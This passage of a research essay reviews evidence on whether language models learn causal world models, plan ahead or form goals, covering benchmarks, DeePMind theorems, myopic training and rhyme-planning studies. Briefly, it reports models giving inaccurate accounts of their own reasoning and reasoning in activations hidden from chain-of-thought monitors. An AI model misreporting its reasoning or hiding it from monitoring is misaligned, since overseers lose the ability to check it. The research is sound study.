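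He extends the argument to causes in the world. Suppose rain always makes the street wet, and the street is wet 95% of the time when people are wearing raincoats. A model that relied partly on raincoats would sometimes be wrong, so training should teach it to rely on rain alone. That works if the text mentions whether it rained, but if it mentions only the raincoats, the best predictor will use them. Likewise, a model that reads about a country's chocolate consumption but not its wealth lowers its loss by using that consumption to predict the country's number of Nobel laureates.

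A model can also predict causes from effects. After "the street was wet because of the", it should give "rain" a high probability, although wet streets do not cause rain. So in training, a model learns which words help predict later words, and these may or may not correspond to causes in the world.

Pietsch recognises part of this problem. His account requires that everything relevant to the next word, apart from the words being compared, either stays the same or appears in the text so far. He accepts that this condition sometimes fails, and that training text may not vary enough to separate two explanations. I find his account more convincing about how models learn which words matter than about how they learn causes.

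### Causal structure in board games

Causes are easier to check in board games. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2024) looked for causal structure in two transformers, one trained on about 132,000 human games of Othello and the other on 2.9 million human games of chess. An early move in Othello may make a later move legal by flipping a disc, so the first move is a cause of the second.

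The researchers treated the attention between moves in the last layer as a measure of how much each move influences later ones, directly or through other moves. They used statistical tests on these numbers to produce a causal graph for each game and a score for how clear the graph was. On random games unlike the training data, both networks were more likely to predict a legal move when the graph was clearer. Removing the attention heads with the clearest graphs did more damage than removing those with the least clear.

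This is suggestive, but a network that processes a position poorly might produce both a muddled graph and an illegal move without using the graph for anything. Much of the causal interpretation also comes from the method, which assumes that influences add up linearly and takes the direction of each arrow from the order of the moves. Rohekar and colleagues acknowledge that attention alone supports only inferences at Pearl's first level. The earlier experiments that edited a network's internal representation of the Othello board are stronger evidence, because the network predicted suitable moves even for boards that no legal game could reach.

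### Causal reasoning benchmarks

CLadder, a test from 2023, contains program-generated yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes a causal structure and gives some probabilities. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes an early set of 10,000 questions, which were very difficult for the language models of the time. Corr2Cause, also from 2023, tests whether a model can tell if a causal claim follows from a list of which variables are correlated. Most models scored close to chance on it. Fine-tuned models did better, but their scores fell when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

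Recent reasoning models regularly score above 90% on CLadder. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that this is probably because the models have learned patterns in the program's questions from copies online. A random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, averaged 87% using only superficial features of the questions. For many questions about the effect of an action, comparing the first two probabilities nearly always gives the right answer, though it would give the wrong one in the chocolate example.

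When Clarke's group deleted the causal structure from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance when the questions lacked some or all of the necessary probabilities. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" reliably reversed GPT-5.2's answer. On CounterBench, a similar test with abstract variable names, leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing.

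These results make a high CLadder score poor evidence of causal reasoning, but it is less certain why the language models did poorly on CounterBench. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench. If the language models had learned the same superficial patterns, they should have done well too. Perhaps they learned different patterns, or perhaps something about CounterBench's questions is difficult for them.

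The scores are also weak evidence about pretraining, because the models had all been post-trained. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open, instruction-tuned models that had probably not seen CLadder. The models initially scored between 52% and 64%, but all scored above 80% after training on 2,000 CLadder examples and above 94% after 16,000. A modest amount of later training can therefore produce an excellent score regardless of what a model learned about causes in pretraining. Testing base and post-trained versions of the same model on new causal questions would be more informative, provided the base model got worked examples showing the format.

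### What robust agents must have learned

Two theorems from Google DeepMind show what an agent must have learned, given what it can do. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that makes a decision based on what it can observe and then gets a payoff. The decision does not affect the environment. Predicting a label is one such task, where a lower loss means a higher payoff.

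Suppose someone intervenes on the environment, for example by fixing a variable or shifting its value, and tells the agent what changed. If the agent would decide optimally after every intervention in a large set, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal links and probabilities among all the variables that influence the payoff. This holds for almost all environments, except those where the probabilities happen to balance exactly. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is slightly inaccurate and may miss weak causal links.

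In the chocolate example, a good predictor that learned chocolate had become compulsory would put the chance of many laureates at 1/4 in the first world and 1/2 in the second. To be right in both worlds, it would need information that distinguishes them. Richens and Everitt give a more practical example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To judge their risks without trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

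Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions do affect their environment. A goal of depth $n$ has up to $n$ steps that the agent must complete in order. Suppose that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If an action in some state leads to a particular next state with probability $P$, we can estimate $P$ from the agent's choices with an error of at most

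$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an optimal agent and a true probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 at a depth of 51 and 0.01 at a depth of 5,001.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice of goals. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 35% of the time. We ask the agent either to make the door open at most $k$ times in 20 presses or to make it open more than $k$ times, and its first action shows which goal it has chosen. An optimal agent chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is 6 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 7. From this switch we can infer that the probability is roughly a third, even if the agent doesn't store this number anywhere in particular.

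The result is different for a myopic agent, here meaning one that only pursues outcomes it can achieve with its next action. Even if the agent is optimal, its choices place no useful limits on any of the probabilities. For example, an agent choosing the better of two buttons would make the same choice whether they worked 60% and 50% of the time or 90% and 10%.

The 2025 theorem also gives less causal information than the 2024 one. It establishes what the agent's actions lead to, but if two features of the environment change together, it may not establish which caused the other.

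### Whether the theorems apply to a text predictor

The 2025 theorem does not apply to a language model in pretraining, because the model has no goals to carry out and takes no actions that affect the text. The result about myopic agents does not apply either, even though each prediction is scored separately. That result is about how little we can learn from an agent's choice of action, whereas a language model outputs probabilities. An ideal predictor's outputs directly give the probability of moving from one stretch of text to the next, but those probabilities do not necessarily describe how the world works.

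*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the full state of their environment. The goals still have to concern the true state. An agent whose goals concern only its observations can be optimal without knowing the world that produces them. The pretraining objective is a goal of this kind because it concerns only tokens.

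A post-trained model that carries out long software tasks is much closer to the agents in the 2025 theorem, because it receives goals, acts and sees results. But the theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. Software tasks can violate that last assumption, since a model that deletes the only copy of a file cannot get it back. If the result did carry over approximately, it would show what the model had learned by the end of all its training, and pretraining might account for only part of that.

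Richens and Everitt's theorem is more relevant to pretraining because it covers prediction, but pretraining does not meet its robustness assumption. The theorem requires good decisions after interventions on every relevant variable, and pretraining never tests most of these interventions. A language model can have a low average loss on its training text and still predict badly after an intervention that the text rarely describes. Richens and Everitt also point out that an incentive to learn a causal model does not help if the training data are not enough to identify the right one.

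If a language model correctly predicts the results of many different interventions, including ones unlike any in its training text, its predictions must contain information about the causes involved. Richens and Everitt expect that a model robust to a smaller set of changes would still need some causal knowledge, but they have not proved it. Researchers would have to show directly that a language model has this robustness.

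Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model contains enough information to find good decisions for any payoff that depends on the variables it covers. A text predictor that had learned such a model would contain enough information to identify means that serve many different goals, even if it had none of those goals itself.

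## Whether models compute now what only later words need

Pursuing a goal requires looking ahead as well as knowing about causes. Pretraining can reward looking ahead even though it scores each prediction only on the next token. A transformer's earlier positions pass activations to later ones, and training changes the earlier computation when that would have improved a later prediction. A network can therefore learn preparatory computation, which is computation at one word that helps only at a later one. How much of it language models do depends on the task, the model and, to an inconvenient degree, how the term is defined.

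### How a later error changes earlier computation

Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "night" and the second in "light", and the network gave "light" too low a probability. That prediction used activations from the line break, so backpropagation also calculates how the computation there contributed to the error. If a stronger record of the "-ight" sound at the line break would have helped, gradient descent adjusts the weights to produce one, even if the sound doesn't help predict the first word of the second line.

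Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the training signal as a sum. Let $\ell_j$ be the expected loss at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ the weights as the network uses them at position $i$. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so their gradient adds up the effect of each position on its own prediction and on all later ones:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

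The terms with $j = i$ concern the present prediction, and those with $j > i$ concern later predictions. Only the later terms can reward computation that doesn't help the present prediction, and they seem to be weaker. In checkpoints of Pythia-410M, a base model, the gradient from later predictions was consistently smaller than the gradient from present ones.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Researchers can often read something about later tokens from a model's present activations. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the network computes something because later positions will need it, even though it is irrelevant to the present prediction. With breadcrumbs, the features that most help the present prediction also happen to help later ones. After "the keys", for example, knowing that the subject is plural may help predict the next word, and it will also help predict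 a verb five words later. Even if the computation at each position were optimized only to predict the next word, it would still produce this information, and later positions could use it.

Wu's group used myopic training to separate the two explanations. In myopic training, the loss at each position adjusts only the computation at that position, with activations from earlier positions held fixed. The network can still learn to use those activations at later positions, but training doesn't adjust the earlier computation to make them more useful there. A myopic network can therefore follow breadcrumbs but cannot learn to pre-cache. The myopia gap is the difference between the lowest losses that myopic and ordinary networks can reach.

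### A task that requires preparation

Wu's group first built a task in which preparation should matter a great deal. At each position $n$, a small transformer reads a random number $x_n$ and a switch, which is on with probability $p$. If the switch is off, the right answer is $x_n$. If it is on, the right answer is

$$\sin(10x_{n-1}) + \sin(10x_{n-2}) + \dots + \sin(10x_{n-10})$$

A two-layer network can do well by computing the sine of the current number in its first layer, at every position, even though that sine is never part of the current answer. Its second layer then adds up the previous ten sines. Without this preparation, the second layer has to compute ten sines at once from the raw numbers, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

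| Probability that the switch is on | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with ordinary training | 0.0074 | 0.0030 | 0.016 | 0.096 |
| Loss with myopic training | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.10 |

Wu's group divided these losses by $p$ to make the columns comparable. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26 on this scale, so the myopic networks learned very little about the sines. In the last column, the switch is on only one time in a hundred, and later positions never need about nine in ten of the sines, yet the network with ordinary training learned to compute them.

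Probes confirmed how the ordinary networks did it. After the first layer, a linear probe could read $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ but not the sines of earlier numbers, which appeared only after the second layer. The probe can't have computed the sine itself, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ are almost uncorrelated.

This is close to an ideal experiment for showing why a mechanism exists, because the two kinds of network had the same design and data and differed only in whether later errors could shape earlier computation. Next-token training also lets later errors shape earlier computation, so it can in principle produce preparatory computation. The experiment doesn't establish whether preparing for later words helps enough on ordinary text for training to produce it.

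### Preparation in ordinary text

For text, Wu and colleagues trained networks with GPT-2's design and 124 million weights from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary network reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40. A third network, in which each position had access only to its own token, reached 5.33. Access to earlier tokens therefore reduced the loss by 2.05 nats per token, and the myopic network achieved 94% of that reduction without any preparation for later tokens.

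The myopic network predicted better than the ordinary one near the start of a passage, where there was little past to draw on, and worse later on. This is what one would expect if the ordinary network uses some of its capacity for later tokens, but it doesn't seem to use much. Wu's group trained another network that took its past activations from the finished ordinary network, so it could work only on the next token. Its loss was 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's. At this size, most of what GPT-2 passes forward seems to be breadcrumbs.

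Wu's group also suggests that pre-caching becomes more important as models grow. They gave Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights further training, either ordinary or myopic, and from 70 million weights upwards the gap in loss between the two grew with model size. Their interpretation is plausible, but the models started from ordinary pretrained weights, because the 10 million passages were too few to train the larger ones from scratch. Myopic training therefore had to reorganise networks that may already have relied on preparation. Larger networks may have needed more reorganising, which could also explain the growing gap. Because the passages were only 64 tokens long, the experiment could not detect preparation for anything further ahead.

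### Choosing a word to suit a later one

Other research examines whether models select their current words to fit a word likely to come later. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call this planning only if an internal representation of the later word causes the model both to produce that word (forward planning) and to produce words that lead up to it (backward planning). Being able to read the later word from the activations isn't enough, because a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only ever output 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the model did no planning.

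They tested this on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate the noun to get the article right. The two smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, always answered "a". Accuracy on nouns that need "an" rose steadily with size, to more than 80% in the model with 14 billion weights. The middle-sized models usually produced the noun once they had the correct article, so they could mostly predict the noun but were worse at using it to choose the article.

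To find the mechanism, Hanna and Ameisen broke the models' activations down into features, quantities that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. At the word "is", the largest of these models had active features for "accountant". These activated other features that promote "a" or "an", which raised the probability of "an". When the researchers set features like those for "accountant" to zero, the models became less likely to choose "an" where it was correct. When they multiplied these features by five where a model had failed, its performance on "an" improved greatly. Neither change had much effect on answers that needed "a", the more common article and apparently the default.

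Holding the intermediate features fixed made the effects much weaker, so it is unlikely that the noun features simply resemble the word "an" and promote it directly. A similar mechanism appeared in a counting task, which makes it hard to argue that the models treat "an accountant" as one long word. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the larger models anticipated the "1" and chose "is", whereas small models produced sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

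The ability is patchy, however. In Spanish, where the choice is between "el" and "la", the models had few such features, and changing them had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn separate mechanisms for separate tasks, starting with those that reduce the loss most.

This kind of planning is almost the opposite of pre-caching. Pre-caching is work that doesn't help predict the next token, but the "accountant" features do help. The writer of the training text had already chosen the noun when they wrote "an", so a good predictor of "an" has to guess the noun. Learning this requires no error signal from later positions, so in principle a myopic network could learn it too. The article experiments are therefore good evidence that models anticipate later words, but almost no evidence of pre-caching.

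Hanna and Ameisen also showed that probes can suggest planning where there may be none. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama 3 8B, a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. But when they swapped in activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The continuations also did little to set up their particular animals. For example, one described a fox as "small" and "curious", words that fit many other animals.

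### Planning a rhyme

Rhyme is a better test of preparation, because the rhyming word usually comes several words after the line break. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to write freely and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit", and the words leading up to it changed as well. When active, the "rabbit" features promoted the word "like", which sets up a comparison.

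They could also make the model end a line with a word that was not among its own candidates. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, injecting "green" led to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot example, making the same change at any other position had no effect. So for this couplet, the model stores its choice of final word at the line break and writes the line to fit it.

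Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their method misses some of the features. They also say their way of tracing the model's computation gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successes. The carrot couplet shows that a language model can plan a line this way, but not how often it does.

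Open models mostly seem to do something simpler than planning rhymes in advance. In the couplets that Hanna and Ameisen studied, the larger Qwen3 models showed little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending became active, and the model retrieved the rhyming sound from the end of the first line. Boosting those features early in the line made most of the models rhyme more than two words too soon. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens at every step, so it can often look up a rhyme at the last moment instead of preparing it.

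Hanna and Ameisen could make the larger models switch to another rhyme by changing the features at the end of the first line, so they count this as forward planning. To test for backward planning, they compared second lines that a model had written with and without this change. They removed the last word of each line and had the model fill it in while steered towards the new rhyme. The model reached that rhyme about equally often with both sets of lines, so the lines written with the change did not seem to lead up to it any better. A few features for specific words did shape short phrases such as "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets.

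Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method and 23 models. They averaged a model's activations over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token while the model read a new first line. In Gemma 2 9B, this changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then took second lines the models had written, deleted the first line and the final word, and asked the models to fill in the missing word. Every model, including those with only a billion weights, restored the original rhyme more often than chance.

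The two studies disagree less than they appear to. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the intervention keeps pushing the model towards the new rhyme as it finishes the line, so it can reach that rhyme however the line is worded. In Maar's test, the wording is the only clue to the rhyme, which makes small effects easier to detect. But success in Maar's test doesn't show that the model had planned the rhyme when it began the line. A phrase such as "bathed in a golden" leads naturally to "light", and the model might have settled on the rhyme only a few words earlier.

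We can learn more about preparation from where the information is located. Ma and Rui tested 14 models, and their probes could read a coming rhyme at the line break even in models that did not use it there. When they replaced the activations at the line break in every layer, 67% of the completions from Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme, compared with at most 7% in each of the other 13 models.

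In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activations at the rhyme word works only up to about layer 30. After that, replacing them at the line break works instead, because the model has copied the rhyme there for later positions to use. In ordinary prose, Ma and Rui's probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did, and eight places is about the average distance from the line break to the rhyme. So the models do not store this much about distant words everywhere.

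Size alone does not explain which models use the line break. Within the Gemma 3 family, only the largest model does, but Llama 3.1 70B does not. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break in only two models, Gemma-3-27B and the smaller Gemma 2 9B. Even Gemma-3-27B does not need the copy at the line break. It still rhymed well when they blocked attention to either the rhyme word or the line break, and failed only when they blocked both.

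Copying a sound forward so that later words can use it looks like preparatory computation, and so does choosing "rabbit" before the line starts. But nobody has trained one of these models myopically and checked whether the rhyme still appears at the line break, so the model may store the rhyme because it helps predict the next few words.

### What pretraining can produce alone

Wu's networks were trained only on prediction, so any preparation they do comes from pretraining. Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained further after pretraining, so we can't tell from its couplets which stage taught it to plan them.

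The experiments on "a" and "an" mostly used post-trained models, but Hanna and Ameisen repeated the basic tests on the base versions. The base models with at least 1.7 billion weights were slightly better at choosing "an". In the counting task, only the post-trained models learned to choose "is" reliably, though the base models could work out the number. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the article task resembles ordinary text, whereas the counting task involves mathematics, a focus of post-training.

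Maar's group tested the base and post-trained versions of every model except one. They could change rhymes and articles in the base models, though usually less strongly than in the post-trained ones, and the base models were also weaker at rhyming. Both Gemma models that use the line break do so in their base versions too, which suggests that the mechanism Ma and Rui found in Gemma-3-27B does not depend on post-training, although they do not specify which versions they tested. Training on prediction alone is therefore enough to make a model anticipate a rhyme and, in at least two cases, move that information to the line break. Post-training seems to strengthen the tendency.

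### A planning task that prediction fails to teach

In one well-known case, next-token training does not produce the lookahead a task requires, even though lookahead would lower the loss. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan used a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a central node. The model reads a shuffled list of the connections and the name of the node at the end of one arm, then has to write out the path from the centre to that node.

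Suppose one arm runs from 12 to 7, 31 and 5, another runs from 12 to 40, 9 and 22, and the target is 22. The answer is 12, 40, 9, 22, and the only hard step is choosing 40 over 7. A person would probably start at 22 and trace the arm backwards. But teacher forcing gives the network the correct path so far at every step. Once it has 40, it can find 9 by looking up what 40 connects to, and then find 22 the same way.

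The network learns this shortcut quickly. The later steps then produce almost no error, so they no longer provide a signal for learning to trace the whole arm. Only the error on the first choice remains, and Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks never learned to reduce it. They picked an arm at random, although they could learn the task if they had to write the path in reverse.

The sine task also required computation for later positions, and ordinary training succeeded on it. One likely reason is that even a rough estimate of each sine lowers the loss a little, whereas tracing an arm halfway doesn't help the model make the first choice. Gradient descent follows small improvements, so it may never find a skill that doesn't lower the loss until it is complete.

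Arvid Frydenlund replied in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) that networks can learn the task with teacher forcing in other settings. He traced part of the difficulty to how the task is represented, and found that it helps to train on the same graph with several targets. So the failure is not an absolute limit on next-token prediction, but it still shows that training may not produce something just because it would lower the loss.

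Hanna and Ameisen apply the idea to the choice between "a" and "an". If a model fails to anticipate "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an", which makes the noun easy to predict, so the mistake raises the loss on only one token. When a model continues its own text during reinforcement learning, a bad early choice can spoil everything after it, so they expect that kind of training to encourage planning more. Maar's group found stronger planning after instruction tuning, but this fits the prediction loosely at best, since instruction tuning can use teacher forcing too.

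### Reasoning without writing it down

Rhymes and articles need only a little lookahead. Current models can also reason through steps in their activations without writing them out. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku internally represents Texas and then answers "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced its Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". They also found signs of a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route.

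A model's own account of such steps can be wrong. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the rough size of the sum and separately works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it instead described the standard method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

The steps in the Dallas example can all take place at the same position, so they don't necessarily involve preparation. Multiplication gives clearer evidence of work spread over several positions. Wu and colleagues trained networks to multiply numbers of up to five digits, which they padded with zeros. A padding zero is trivial to predict, so the network is free to do other work at that position. With more padding, the ordinary network improved, and when the numbers were padded to ten digits it got 99% of the products of two five-digit numbers right. The myopic network's accuracy fell from 39% to 5% as padding increased. Wu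 and colleagues infer that the ordinary network used the padding for calculation, while the padding only made the relevant digits harder for the myopic network to find.

This ability matters in practice because developers check many models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before an answer. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, checking this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only actions and outputs, but it cannot reveal steps that a model doesn't write down.

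Next-token training alone can teach some of this. Wu's multiplication networks were trained only on prediction, yet the ordinary one apparently used the padding for calculation it never wrote out. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-step answers are weaker evidence about pretraining, because later training may have contributed to them.

Models may also write reasoning to suit an answer they already have. Earlier researchers found that when a prompt hints at a wrong answer, models often write an explanation that leads to it. Maar and colleagues treat this as planning, because the model must represent the answer before it writes the explanation. That seems right, but the hint puts the answer in the prompt, so the model does not have to look ahead to find it.

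### Preparation or a goal

The sine network is a clear example of a model that computes in advance without having a goal. It stores numbers that it will probably use at later positions, but it doesn't represent any outcome as a target, and its outputs don't affect its next inputs.

Claude's "rabbit" comes much closer to a goal in the sense used here, an outcome that a model represents and selects its outputs to bring about. The model represents how the line will end and chooses words that lead there. If researchers change the represented ending, the model chooses different words to suit it. By that definition, the model seems to have a goal that lasts for one line.

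It is harder to show that the goal is instrumental, meaning that the model aims for "rabbit" only as a means to the rhyme. Some evidence suggests that it does. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "habit", which also rhymes, though both words were already candidates. But when they made "green" the planned word in a poem whose first line ended in "light", the model wrote towards "green" and lost the rhyme. If the word were only a means to the rhyme, the model should have dropped it. However, the intervention may have been strong enough to override any check on whether the word rhymed.

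A system with a goal should also be able to reach it after some interference. In the counting task, Hanna and Ameisen forced models to continue from the wrong verb. When three dogs were left but the text read "Now there is", the larger Qwen3 models often gave the number as 1, which made the sentence grammatical but false. A person who wanted to report the right number could have written "there is a group of three dogs". The models behaved more like predictors of how such a sentence usually continues. When the wrong article was forced instead, they produced their planned noun more often, up to 30 or 40% of the time.

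Pretraining suggests a simpler description of most of these plans. A person who writes a couplet often has the rhyme in mind, so a network that predicts couplets well will guess at it. When the network reads someone else's poem, its "rabbit" features are a guess about the rhyme the poet will use. When the network writes, the same guess influences the words it produces, which makes the guess more likely to come true. In both Lindsey's experiments and Hanna and Ameisen's, the features also respond to the word in ordinary text where nobody is planning anything, so they don't seem to mark the word as something to aim for.

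The plan is still a cause of what the model writes, but it covers only a few words, and these experiments show no sign that it serves any outcome beyond the text. Whether a predictor might also steer a text to make it easier to predict is a separate question, because that would require it to prefer some continuations for the sake of its own accuracy, which anticipating a rhyme does not require.

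## How training compares with natural selection

Natural selection is the standard example of a simple criterion producing complicated abilities. It favoured whatever helped organisms leave descendants, and one result was a brain that can do arithmetic without thinking about descendants. Many people similarly argue that although training favours whatever lowers the loss, the trained network may do reasoning that isn't about tokens.

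The comparison with natural selection is hard to fault as an argument about what is possible. The philosopher David Chalmers (2023) uses it in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* to answer the charge that language models are stochastic parrots. He distinguishes the training process from what a trained model does when it runs. Training minimises errors in matching strings, but the best way to do that may involve a world model, just as seeing and flying turned out to be good ways to leave descendants. For example, a robust model of the New York subway would greatly help to predict what people write about the subway.

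Chalmers concludes only that it is an empirical question whether current models have world models. The networks trained on Manhattan taxi routes are a good reason for that caution, because they predicted well but implied impossible streets.

### Two levels of optimisation

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks next-token prediction should be compared to learning within a lifetime, rather than to evolution as it usually is. Evolution shaped the human genome, which builds a brain that learns. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. Language models also have two levels, because companies design the training and the training adjusts the weights. On this view, evolution corresponds to the companies.

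Alexander still uses the comparison with reproduction because it is easier to grasp, but his corrected version makes the same point. A child learns addition partly because only addition lets the child correctly predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". When the child later does a sum, the child isn't aware of predicting anything.

Some of his readers objected that people don't only predict, but also have reasons for speaking and check what they are about to say. Prediction might explain how a brain comes to model the world, but not why a person says anything. Another reader observed that the essay only refutes the argument that a model can't think because it's "just a next-token predictor", which doesn't show that the model can think. Both points seem right to me.

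### Genes and tokens

Grzankowski and colleagues draw on a different part of biology. Their argument about Play-Doh depends on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it is no reason to call a base model more than a next-token predictor. Their second argument does apply to base models.

The gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams proposed and Richard Dawkins made famous, holds that genes are the only units on which selection acts. But some genetic elements spread by copying themselves within a genome while disrupting how it works. To understand them, biologists have to consider selection on both the element and the whole genome. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which get copied, from interactors, such as organisms, whose interactions with their environment determine which replicators spread.

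Similarly, Grzankowski and colleagues argue that token-by-token prediction describes how a model assembles a sentence but leaves out the structure that makes the sentence sensible. They imagine one model trained on baseball and another on baking. Both predict the next token, so next-token prediction doesn't explain why the first can generate the names of pitchers from the 1970s but not instructions for whisking an egg. Explaining that requires knowing which associations among tokens each model has learned.

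The two models learned to predict different texts, as a defender of "just a next-token predictor" could point out, but a defender who says this concedes that the phrase alone explains little. The biological parallel is too loose to support the argument, because the tokens in a sentence don't compete to be copied as genes do. I think the argument would be just as good without it.

### Adaptation-executers

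Organisms mostly don't pursue reproduction as a goal, even though evolution optimised them for it. Yudkowsky (2007) explains why in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, using a phrase from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. An organism carries out the adaptations that helped its ancestors reproduce, rather than working out what would help it reproduce now.

His example is the taste bud. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them tended to leave more descendants. That history produced the taste bud, a sensor connected to circuits that make a person want more of similar food. In a rich country today, it may lead a person to eat a harmful diet of ice cream. Only the sensor and its circuits are inside the person, and nothing in them refers to descendants.

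A common objection is that this confuses why organisms behave as they do, which fitness explains, with how they do it, which adaptations explain. An animal in unfamiliar surroundings may still be maximising fitness as best it can with outdated expectations, just as a chess program that misjudges a position is still choosing moves to win.

The two descriptions predict different behaviour, though, when the expectations are corrected. Someone trying to have as many descendants as possible would stop using contraception once they learned that it prevents pregnancy, but most people know this and use it for that reason. The same test distinguished the person saving for retirement from the squirrel.

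The equivalent claim about a language model is that it performs computations that lowered the loss during training, without working out each time what would do so. Claude's line-counting mechanism is a small example, since the string "@@" can disrupt it even in ordinary prose.

### Capabilities and drives

People conclude from evolution that selection for reproduction produced both capabilities, such as eyesight, and drives, such as hunger, which animals satisfy for their own sake. These two conclusions need separate evidence.

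*Willpower, Human and Machine*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, describes how drives differ from simpler adaptations. Early organisms had fixed behaviours such as growing towards light. Later animals had drives such as hunger and lust, and worked out how to satisfy them in their current situation. Alexander opens his fridge and eats a slice of Swiss cheese because he is hungry and knows where the cheese is, not because his genes specify that behaviour.

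Hunger evolved because eating helps animals reproduce, but people usually want to eat for its own sake. Their instrumental goals are things like opening the fridge to get food. So even if training resembled evolution perfectly, we should expect a model to pursue, for their own sake, things that went along with low loss during training, rather than pursue them as a means to low loss. It might then also develop instrumental goals that helped it get those things.

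Natural selection produces drives such as hunger because an animal's actions affect what happens to it, and a genome can't list the right action for every situation. A drive lets the animal find the action itself. In pretraining, the network's outputs don't change the training text, so wanting an outcome can't lower the loss by helping to bring that outcome about. Training could still produce goals by some other route, for example as a by-product of learning to search for good predictions, but hunger is not a good precedent for that.

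Alexander's corrected levels support the same conclusion. People gain knowledge of the world through predictive learning, while their genome builds the circuits behind hunger and pain. If pretraining corresponds to predictive learning, the comparison supports the lesson about capabilities but gives little support to the one about drives. Reinforcement learning in post-training is a closer match for both, because the model acts and training strengthens behaviour based on the result.

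### Where the processes differ

| | Natural selection | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Source of changes | Random mutation and the mixing of genes | A gradient calculated for every weight |
| What changes | How common each gene is in a population | One set of weights |
| Size | About 3 billion base pairs in the human genome | 405 billion weights in Llama 3.1 405B |
| Feedback | Mostly how many offspring an individual leaves | An error for every token |
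| Learning by an individual | Mostly lost at death, except what culture passes on | Learning from context, lost when the text ends |

Mutations occur without regard to whether they help, while a gradient shows which way to change every weight at once to lower the loss. Even so, in simplified models with very small mutations, selection moves a population on average in the direction that raises fitness fastest, much as gradient descent moves weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. People dispute how much this similarity tells us about real organisms or real training runs. Both processes clearly have difficulty producing abilities that are useless until complete. Eyes could evolve because even a patch of light-sensitive skin is useful. The networks in the star-graph experiment had no useful partial ability to build on, and they never learned to trace an arm back to the centre.

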